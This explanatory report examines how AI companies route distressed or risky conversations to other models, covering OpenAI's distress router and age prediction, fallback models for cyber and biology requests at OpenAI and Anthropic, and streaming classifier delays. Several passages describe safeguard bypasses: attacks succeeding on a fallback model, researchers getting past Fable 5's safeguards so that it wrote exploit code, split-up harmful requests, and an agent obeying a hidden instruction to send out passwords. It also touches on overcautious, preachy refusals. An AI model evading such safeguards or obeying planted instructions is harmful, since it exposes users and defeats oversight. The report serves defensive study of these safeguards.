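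Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o: 39% fewer for severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer for self-harm and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than OpenAI's estimates from real use, even though the clinicians used an older model for comparison. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 was about 25% better than GPT-4o on mental health. Combined with the further 65% improvement OpenAI estimated from real use, that would make the total reduction about 74%, compared with the 39% the clinicians found. The two methods used different conversations and standards, so they don't contradict each other, but the clinicians' figure is a reason not to treat 65% as a general measure of how much safer ChatGPT became. The clinicians agreed with each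 other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

None of these results measures the router separately. In the addendum, OpenAI gave the test conversations directly to each version of the model, so the router never had to detect distress or choose a model. The clinicians also compared models. The estimates from real use could include some effect of routing. For self-harm, OpenAI attributed the fall to the improved model and "additional safeguards," but didn't report how much each contributed. These scores could have improved even if the router missed most people in distress, because the default model that answered them had become better.

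### Switching by predicted age

ChatGPT's restricted mode for teenagers applies to the whole account. By December 2025, OpenAI had begun introducing a system that predicts which users are under 18, and it described the system the next month in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

An age prediction model estimates whether a user is a minor based on how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, their patterns of use and the age they gave. It may also use the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The prediction can override the date of birth entered at sign-up, and it can change later, so ChatGPT may suddenly switch an adult to the teen mode after months of normal use.

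When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it uses the teen mode. This mode reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that parents who have linked their account to their child's can also receive an alert if the system and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm.

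An adult who ends up in the teen mode by mistake gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can also start verification from the account settings. A separate company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It tells OpenAI the person's date of birth or estimated age but doesn't share the images, which it deletes within seven days. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that account's age. Verification isn't available for every account, but OpenAI says adults can use it at any time if a new prediction has moved them into the teen mode.

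A wrong age prediction lasts longer than a mistake by the distress router, which decides again with the next message. It affects every conversation until the prediction changes or a misclassified adult proves their age by giving a face scan or an ID to an outside company. But a teenager who hides their distress still gets the stricter rules, because those rules don't depend on recognizing danger in a particular message.

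OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is imperfect but gives no error rate there. It has published tests of how its models treat users already identified as teenagers. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on models released that August, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the teen rules in 99% of difficult conversations about self-harm and 81% of those about eating disorders. These tests don't cover teenagers whom the age prediction model mistakes for adults, who wouldn't get the same protection.

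### After GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, along with GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5 models. It planned to remove GPT-4.5 in June and the older reasoning model o3 in August. After October 2025, the router had mostly switched people in distress from older models to the current default, so these retirements left far fewer conversations for it to switch.

OpenAI had already reduced switching in ChatGPT on December 11, 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that the company stopped automatically sending difficult questions to a reasoning model for people on its free plan and its cheapest subscription. This probably mattered little for people in distress, since the October change already sent them to an Instant model.

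It is unclear whether the distress router still runs. OpenAI's log of model changes, which continues to August 2026, has no entry after October 2025 about changing or ending the router. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) still listed "routing to specific safer models" among the steps the company could take if real use revealed a problem. By May 2026, OpenAI's emphasis had moved to the model's own behavior. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that writes short, temporary notes about serious warning signs so that the model can consider them in later conversations. The article doesn't mention switching to another model.

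That month, OpenAI also began letting adults name someone it may alert if they seem to need support (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Unlike a change of model, this can bring in another person, but only for users who have set it up in advance.

ChatGPT's current design also makes the original plan harder to apply. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the standard chat model since October 2026 has been GPT-6 Luna on the free and low-cost Go plans, and GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Reasoning is now a setting that ranges from Instant to Extra High, so OpenAI could respond to distress by making the same model reason for longer, but it hasn't said in those notes whether it does. The safety scores for the August 2026 models don't show whether longer reasoning would help, because OpenAI tested those models only at their lowest reasoning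 setting.

Relying on the default model removes the risk that a router will miss someone in distress, but any change in the model's behavior then affects everyone. After users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant could be overly cautious or preachy, OpenAI reduced unnecessary refusals and moralizing in GPT-5.3 Instant. A router could have kept the more cautious style for conversations that seemed to need it.

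A new default model can also handle a crisis worse than the one it replaces. In August 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations with users who tried to draw out harmful replies. About 10% of its replies in the self-harm conversations broke the rules, compared with 3% for the model it was replacing. OpenAI released it anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the difference. If the simulations prove more accurate than the trials, a router could help only if OpenAI kept a safer model available.

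Anthropic, another chatbot maker, documents its model switching in detail, but none of the routes it has published for its main models is specifically for people in distress.

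## How do AI companies switch dangerous requests to weaker models?

When someone asks an AI model for help breaking into a computer network, the wording rarely shows whether the person is a criminal or a security consultant testing a client's defenses. This uncertainty matters less if the AI company passes the request to a model that is bad at breaking into networks, because even a helpful answer from that model would teach a criminal little they couldn't have found elsewhere.

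### What the switch assumes about the two models

Safety researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other sources offer. Suppose hacking skill is scored from 0 to 100, and an attacker can reach 50 with free tools and other companies' models. The default model would raise the score to 80, and the fallback model to 55. Switching the attacker to the fallback model would cut the uplift from 30 points to 5.

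These numbers change as models improve. If the company replaces the fallback model with a newer one that reaches 70, an attacker switched to it gets 20 points of uplift, even though the classifier and the router work as before. An upgraded fallback model therefore needs a new safety check. If other companies' models later reach 70 too, the uplift from the fallback model falls to zero, and even the default model adds only 10 points. So a fallback model that stays the same becomes safer as other companies' models improve.

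Switching to a weaker model reduces risk only if that model is worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback model for biology because it is worse than Fable 5 at long research projects, but that is little evidence that it is worse at answering short questions. If both models can answer a single question about a virus equally well, switching between them does not make anyone safer.

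A fallback model can also be easier to manipulate. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests for Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. This is less worrying when the attacker wants expert help, which a weak model can't provide much of, than when the harm takes no special skill, such as an AI agent obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a file and sending someone's passwords to a stranger.

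### OpenAI's switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

OpenAI used this kind of switch for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level could, for example, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out.

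A fast classifier passed anything about cybersecurity to a slower one, which checked whether it belonged to one of three main classes:

- Low-risk dual use meant legitimate or educational work that could support an attack if someone misused it.
- High-risk dual use included complex exploits and large-scale scanning, but nothing destructive.
- Harmful actions included stealing passwords or data and running malware on other people's systems.

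OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk work, leave out the most dangerous details in high-risk work, and refuse harmful actions. The classifiers were a second safeguard, and OpenAI used their results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

That model was GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The whole request went to GPT-5.2, and the user could see the change in a notice or in the logs. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send everything from that account to GPT-5.2, including ordinary programming. The user then had to wait for the restriction to end or apply for trusted access, in which a company relaxes its safeguards for people whose identity or purpose it has verified.

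OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program covered work such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and taking malware apart to study it. Most people didn't need it, because OpenAI gave logged-in users the model's advanced cyber abilities by default and required proof of identity only from those who often used the riskier ones. Verified users who kept asking for harmful actions could still lose access.

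The evidence that GPT-5.2 was much worse at hacking is mixed. The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks on simulated networks, all 15 scenarios | 80% | 47% |
| OpenAI: the 11 scenarios with results for both models | 91% | 64% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
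| Irregular: avoiding detection | 53% | 53% |

In OpenAI's test, a model passed a scenario if it completed the attack at least once in 16 tries. On the 11 scenarios where GPT-5.2 Thinking had a result, it passed seven and GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. OpenAI's overall figure of 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking exaggerates the gap between the two models because it counts four scenarios without a result as failures.

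Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of its test categories. However, Irregular gave the two models different software for running commands, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Overall, GPT-5.3-Codex was probably better at long, multi-stage attacks, but for help with a single vulnerability, the switch may have made little difference.

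### What applies to GPT-6

OpenAI now offers specialist cybersecurity models, which customers need approval to use. In its developer documentation, OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, one level higher. Trusted Access for Cyber now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Red requires separate approval. Applying doesn't guarantee approval for either tier, and an approved company can't pass its access on to its own customers, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026).

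For these models, OpenAI's API documentation describes errors and suspended access instead of a switch to a weaker model. To get a suspension lifted in less than seven days, a customer has to contact support. Customers who have an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data can also get an error for a single suspicious request, even partway through a reply.

These rules cover only the API. OpenAI says Codex has different safeguards, so switching may continue there. The rules also name only the two Cyber models, so it is unclear how OpenAI treats a suspicious request to a general model such as GPT-6 Sol.

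Putting the dangerous skill in a separate model makes classification easier, because most people can't access that model. But it protects against attacks only if the general models are worse at hacking. That gap may be hard to maintain, since a model that gets better at programming will probably also get better at finding and exploiting bugs.

### Anthropic's one model with two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves) but different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and gave Fable 5 to everyone else.

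At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, along with attempts at distillation. Anthropic soon began switching models for requests about AI development too, which replaced a hidden restriction that researchers had objected to.

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it covered most of biology this time because it was worried about well-funded attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

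Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with its classifiers on, and the model made no progress. But in these tests, flagged requests got a refusal instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result shows that the classifiers recognized ordinary attack requests, but not how far an attacker could get with Opus 4.8's answers, which also affects how safe the switch is.

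### The suspension and return of Fable 5

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, this included Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed a way to check nationality.

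Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected US organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress," according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

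### Which cyber requests Fable 5 should block

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the four classes of cyber use that it trains its classifiers to tell apart:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
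| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, studying malware | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits the uses in the top row because they help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders still have honest reasons for some of them. For example, they regularly practice evading security software to test whether it works.

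High-risk dual use is part of a security professional's daily work. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, and a classifier can't reliably tell either from a message. OpenAI allowed this kind of work for logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex and watched for suspicious patterns, while Anthropic blocked it for everyone on Fable 5.

Finding vulnerabilities can be high-risk or low-risk, depending on what other models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block requests to find it. Once many other models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. Anthropic therefore needs to update the classifiers as other companies' models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

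The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, cheating in video games or getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful.

### Was the June bypass serious?

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code to demonstrate an attack. The company described the behavior as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, similar to requests that its classifiers block only as a precaution. On a severity scale Anthropic later proposed, a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong."

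Officials took it more seriously. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, they reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic fixed the problem. White House adviser David Sacks called it a "safety issue" that Anthropic had to fix before Fable 5 could return. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive*, citing Axios, described a broader worry about a bypass of the classifiers for chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity.

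Anthropic looked at what Fable 5 had produced, while the officials seemed more worried about what it might produce next. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills. If researchers could get past the safeguards within days, someone else might find a more powerful method. Anthropic replied that most bypasses unlock only one narrow behavior, and that nobody had yet found one that unlocked a whole class of harmful requests. But it accepted that it probably can't make any model completely resistant to bypasses.

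Anthropic has the better argument about what the bypass produced, but the code that demonstrated an attack is harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. Fable 5 therefore seems to have done something its safeguards should have stopped, even if the result was harmless in this case.

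### Where each model sends flagged requests

Anthropic has changed its routes several times since June. The table shows its published rules as of late 2026:

| Default model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 (Opus 4.8 at launch) | An Opus model | An Opus model in Anthropic's apps, blocked in the API |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No such classifier | Blocked |
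| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model in Anthropic's apps, blocked in the API |
| Fable 5.2 | Safeguards apply, fallback model not listed | Safeguards apply, fallback model not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Fable 5.2 came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Mythos 5.2 differs only in its looser safeguards. Anthropic's help pages and developer guide list routes for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but not for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 may well use the same routes, but users can't assume so.

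### Why the rules differ by model

Anthropic matches its safeguards to a model's abilities, most clearly in biology. Opus 5 was only moderately better than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic gave it similar biology safeguards and didn't switch its biology requests to a weaker model. Opus 5.5 improved enough that Anthropic gave it classifiers like those on Fable 5. Dual-use questions about viruses, poisons and molecule design now go to Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 still answers everyday questions about symptoms or lab results.

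A fallback model's successor can therefore be too capable to replace it in that role. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted fallback models for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. As long as Anthropic uses this method, it has to keep older models running or find another model that is weak enough.

Fable 5.1 sends riskier cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5. Switching to Opus 5 would also remove some dangerous ability, because Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, does much better than Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests in Anthropic's safety report. But Opus 5 passes its own riskier cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so sending Fable's requests straight there avoids a second switch.

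Models with the same fallback can allow different requests. Opus 5 triggers fewer cybersecurity switches than Fable 5. It lets users search source code, the readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities, but may switch them to the fallback model if they search a compiled program, the form that computers run. This rule probably favors defenders, who usually have the source code of their own software, over attackers, who often have only the compiled version. Fable 5.1 also allows source code searches, but Anthropic otherwise designed its safeguards to block the same risky cyber exchanges as Fable 5's.

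The rules for AI development and distillation exist partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic's developer guide describes the AI-development category as requests that could help build competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because a competitor could copy a model's abilities and release them without safeguards.

### How verified users get the stronger model back

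Trusted access lets companies learn who is asking and why, which their classifiers don't know. Anthropic has two main programs besides Project Glasswing. The Cyber Verification Program reduces the cyber restrictions on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for people doing legitimate defensive work, though it doesn't yet cover Opus 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to Anthropic's most capable models for their own research.

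Anthropic has gradually widened access to Mythos. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. By November, Anthropic was inviting organizations in both fields to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its expanded verification programs.

A company can also lift the safeguards for one subject and keep them for another. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. A virologist could then ask about viruses but not get help with hacking. Keeping the other safeguards on limits the damage if someone gets access who shouldn't have it.

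OpenAI set up similar levels of trust. Besides the identity check for GPT-5.3-Codex, it invited security teams to express interest in more capable or permissive models, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Everyone in the program still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

Vetting can fail too. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker might get through its checks, that the company verifying identities might make mistakes, and that banned users might return under new names. A mistake in vetting could give an attacker the stronger model for months, whereas a classifier that misses a dangerous request lets through one answer. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor people after approving them.

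The programs also leave out some legitimate users. Anthropic's life sciences program is for organizations, so a student or independent researcher who needs Fable's help in virology may have no way to get it. OpenAI lets individuals apply for its cyber program, which reaches more people but requires OpenAI to judge applicants who may have no employer to vouch for them.

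## How much can happen before the switch?

Even when a classifier recognizes a danger correctly, the default model may keep answering until the router acts. There are three ways to measure this delay:

- Computing time is how long the classifier takes to reach a verdict on text it already has.
- Exposed text is the part of a dangerous answer that the user can already see when a mid-stream block arrives.
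- Missed turns are the replies the default model gives between the first clear sign of danger and the first switch.

### How a late verdict becomes text on the screen

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second, and the classifier flags a dangerous passage 1.5 seconds after it begins. By then, 120 tokens of the passage (80 × 1.5), or about 90 words, are on the user's screen. Few people can read that much in 1.5 seconds, but the text stays there unless the service removes it, and a program that receives the answer can save it. Those 90 words may be only the introduction to a long explanation, but in computer code, the same number of tokens may be the part that makes an attack work.

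Some of the delay is deliberate. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in Anthropic's cascade on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Suppose each harmless token scores −2, each harmful token +4, and the probe reacts when the average rises above zero. After five harmful tokens, the average is still slightly negative. The sixth raises it to (6 × 4 − 10 × 2) / 16 = 0.25. At 80 tokens a second, six tokens take less than a tenth of a second, but the second classifier still has to run.

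The measured rate of successful attacks can be low even when a classifier flags attacks late. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, even at the last sentence. They acknowledged that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

### Why checking the question isn't enough

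A router that checked only the user's message would decide before any dangerous text appeared. But the same message can get a harmful answer from one model and a safe one from another. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven freely downloadable models. Although 53% of the prompts had a "malicious" label, only 8.5% got a harmful answer from any model, and just 18 prompts got one from all seven.

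A router that relied on those labels would have switched many people whose default model was about to answer safely. The study probably exaggerates this problem, because many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions and didn't ask for anything harmful. Still, when the researchers hid the answers from four of their trained classifiers, more than half of the exchanges the classifiers flagged were safe.

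Checking only the question also misses danger that first appears in the answer. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable only when the model began putting the pieces together. Even without an attacker, a person losing touch with reality might ask an ordinary question and get a reply that encourages a delusion.

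A check on the answer always comes later, because the classifier must read some of the answer first. Mishra and colleagues found that classifiers that had read 30% of an answer scored about 85–95% as high as they did after reading all of it. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a classifier designed for partial answers caught about half of the harmful ones within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. In a 1,000-token answer, 30% is 300 tokens, so waiting for enough text to classify can expose far more of the answer than 1.5 seconds of computing time, which lets through 120 tokens.

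A classifier can act earlier by predicting how harmful an answer will become. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built one called StreamGuard. They took the beginning of an answer, had four models write four continuations each, and used another AI model to score how harmful each result was. They then trained StreamGuard to predict the average of the 16 scores. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, for example, the target was 0.75, even if the beginning contained nothing harmful.

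In a test on 813 unsafe answers, a flag counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a similar-sized classifier trained to spot the point where an answer becomes unsafe, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Even when a flag is on time, the user may already have seen almost all of the unsafe sentence.

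Earlier flagging also brings more false positives. Training StreamGuard on the worst continuation instead of the average raised on-time flags to 95.1%, but false positives rose from 4.5% to 6.8% on harmless answers that resembled dangerous ones.

### Holding text back or showing it at once

A service can avoid showing unchecked text by holding back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it. At 80 tokens a second, a user would then wait 25 seconds to see any of a 2,000-token answer. Showing each word as it is generated removes that wait but creates what Kavumba and colleagues call an "exposure window," during which unsafe text can reach the user.

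A compromise is to hold back one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides new text until a sentence or part of one is complete. A classifier then checks the new text together with the earlier text, while the model writes the next piece. If the text passes, the user sees it.

The classifier took 36 milliseconds on average to check each piece of about 10 tokens, and a typical answer had 16 pieces. If the model had stopped writing during each check, the answer would have taken 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. Running the checks while the model kept writing added only 36 milliseconds. At 80 tokens a second, the model needs 125 milliseconds to write the next 10 tokens, so every check except the last finishes while it is still writing. At 320 tokens a second, the model gets slightly ahead of the classifier, and the delay rises to about 103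 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying stored answers, so delays might be longer on a busy service.

The user sees text start slightly later and arrive in short bursts. At 80 tokens a second, the first piece would appear about 160 milliseconds after the model began writing. Keeping unchecked text off the screen seems worth these small drawbacks.

Holding text back doesn't help if the classifier approves a dangerous sentence. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five sets of test conversations, but in some of those cases the user would already have seen the first sentence. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the tests included safe answers that were easy to mistake for unsafe ones. Checking more often gives a classifier more chances to make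 a mistake. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer, 16 checks would flag nearly 8% of safe answers.

Other designs have different computing times. *Kelp* (2025) describes a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, while *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests a cascade with three stages. The table compares them with the two systems above:

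| Source | Design | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Kelp* | Reads the model's internal activity at every token | Less than 0.5 ms per token |
| Kavumba and colleagues | Separate classifiers that read the text at every token | 2.4–9.5 ms per check |
| Yu and colleagues | Separate classifier that reads the text after each sentence or part of one | 36 ms per check |
| *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* | Three stages, with uncertain cases passed to the next stage | 59 ms on average, or 75 ms when most cases reached the third stage |

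The researchers used different equipment and tests, so the table doesn't show which design is best. But all of these delays are far shorter than the 1.5 seconds in the earlier example. A delay that long is more likely with a classifier that reasons before classifying a message, like the slower one OpenAI sometimes runs alongside a reply. For a cascade, the average can hide longer delays for suspicious messages, which take the longest to check because they need the strongest classifier.

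### Actions that a switch can't undo

Besides writing text, an AI agent can send emails, delete files or make payments, and switching to another model afterwards doesn't reverse these actions. For example, if a classifier flags an agent's work 1.5 seconds after the agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, the switch can stop further emails, but the stranger will still have the list.

Agents therefore need a check before any action that would be hard to reverse. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check of this kind for dots, the company's always-on agents, which have their own computers and work across the apps a user connects. A pause of a second or two for a check may be noticeable in a chat, but it hardly matters in a task that takes an agent an hour.

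A switch in the middle of a task can also cause new problems. The default model may have moved half a company's files when the conversation is flagged, and the fallback model then has to finish the job or undo it. To do either safely, it needs to know what has already happened. Because Anthropic hands over only the text of an interrupted reply, the fallback model may repeat a web search the default model already ran. Repeating a search does little harm, but a service that handled payments this way could charge someone twice.

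### Waiting for the fallback model

After the router decides to switch, the user has to wait for the fallback model. Suppose the default model spends half a second on a request before a classifier blocks it, and the fallback model then reasons for 20 seconds. The user waits 20.5 seconds for the first word. That may be fine for a hard question about tax law, but someone in a crisis may think nobody will answer.

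OpenAI moved most distress routing to GPT-5 Instant for speed, but it didn't publish waiting times for either model. Without them, it is hard to judge whether the time saved justified Instant's weaker results on self-harm. A service could reduce this tradeoff by showing a crisis line's number immediately while the slower model prepares its reply.

### When the router misses the first clear sign

A fast classifier can still miss a message. Suppose someone writes in their third message that they want to die, but the router doesn't switch models until their seventh. The default model will have answered four messages that should have gone to the other model. If each exchange takes two minutes, the switch comes eight minutes late, and the few milliseconds the classifier takes to run are negligible by comparison.

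If a router catches 80% of clear signs and its mistakes are independent, it will miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Real mistakes are probably less independent, because a classifier that misses someone's slang or indirect way of talking about suicide in one message is likely to miss it in the next. Most people would then get a quick switch, while a few would wait a long time or never get one. OpenAI's published tests don't show how many turns people in distress had to wait. Counting those turns also requires a first clear sign to count from, which some dangerous conversations don't have.

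### When people have to decide

Some safeguards outside the router are much slower because they involve people. One is Trusted Contact, ChatGPT's alert feature for adults. When an automated system detects a possible risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the person they chose, and encourages them to contact that person themselves. Trained reviewers read the case, and ChatGPT sends the alert only if they agree that the concern may be serious. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. An hour is 100,000 times as long as one of SentGuard's checks, but a human reviewer can prevent a mistaken alert that might embarrass or endanger the user.

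Tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents suggest that the wait can be much longer than an hour. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account. In July and early August 2026, they sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that psychiatrists thought should lead ChatGPT to suggest crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After OpenAI launched its new teen features on August 18, another account triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the alert's subject.

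The testers also created more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message was. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This could explain some of the missing alerts, but the testers had linked other accounts for longer than that.

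The organization's explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four alerts. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation that triggered them, so it's unclear whether the three-day delay came from slow detection or slow review. Without that time, parents can't tell how recent the danger is. In the same organization's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar messages led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

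Until an alert arrives, the teenager has only the chatbot's replies. After the August launch, ChatGPT failed to suggest crisis resources in more than a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists thought it should. A fast switch to a better model would be most useful before the alert arrives.

Reviewing a whole account can take longer still, and finding the danger early doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection systems identified the account of a person who would kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, according to DW. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reported that the company's rule was to contact police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical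 harm to others, and that it hadn't found credible or imminent planning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, but a faster classifier would not have changed OpenAI's decision, since the company had found the account eight months before the attack. After the ban, the person kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.

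## Why can a conversation escalate slowly without triggering a switch?

Some conversations become dangerous even though no single message looks dangerous. Someone might mention on Monday that they are sleeping badly, on Thursday that they have stopped seeing friends, and a week later that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. A router that scored each message separately would probably keep the whole conversation on the default model.

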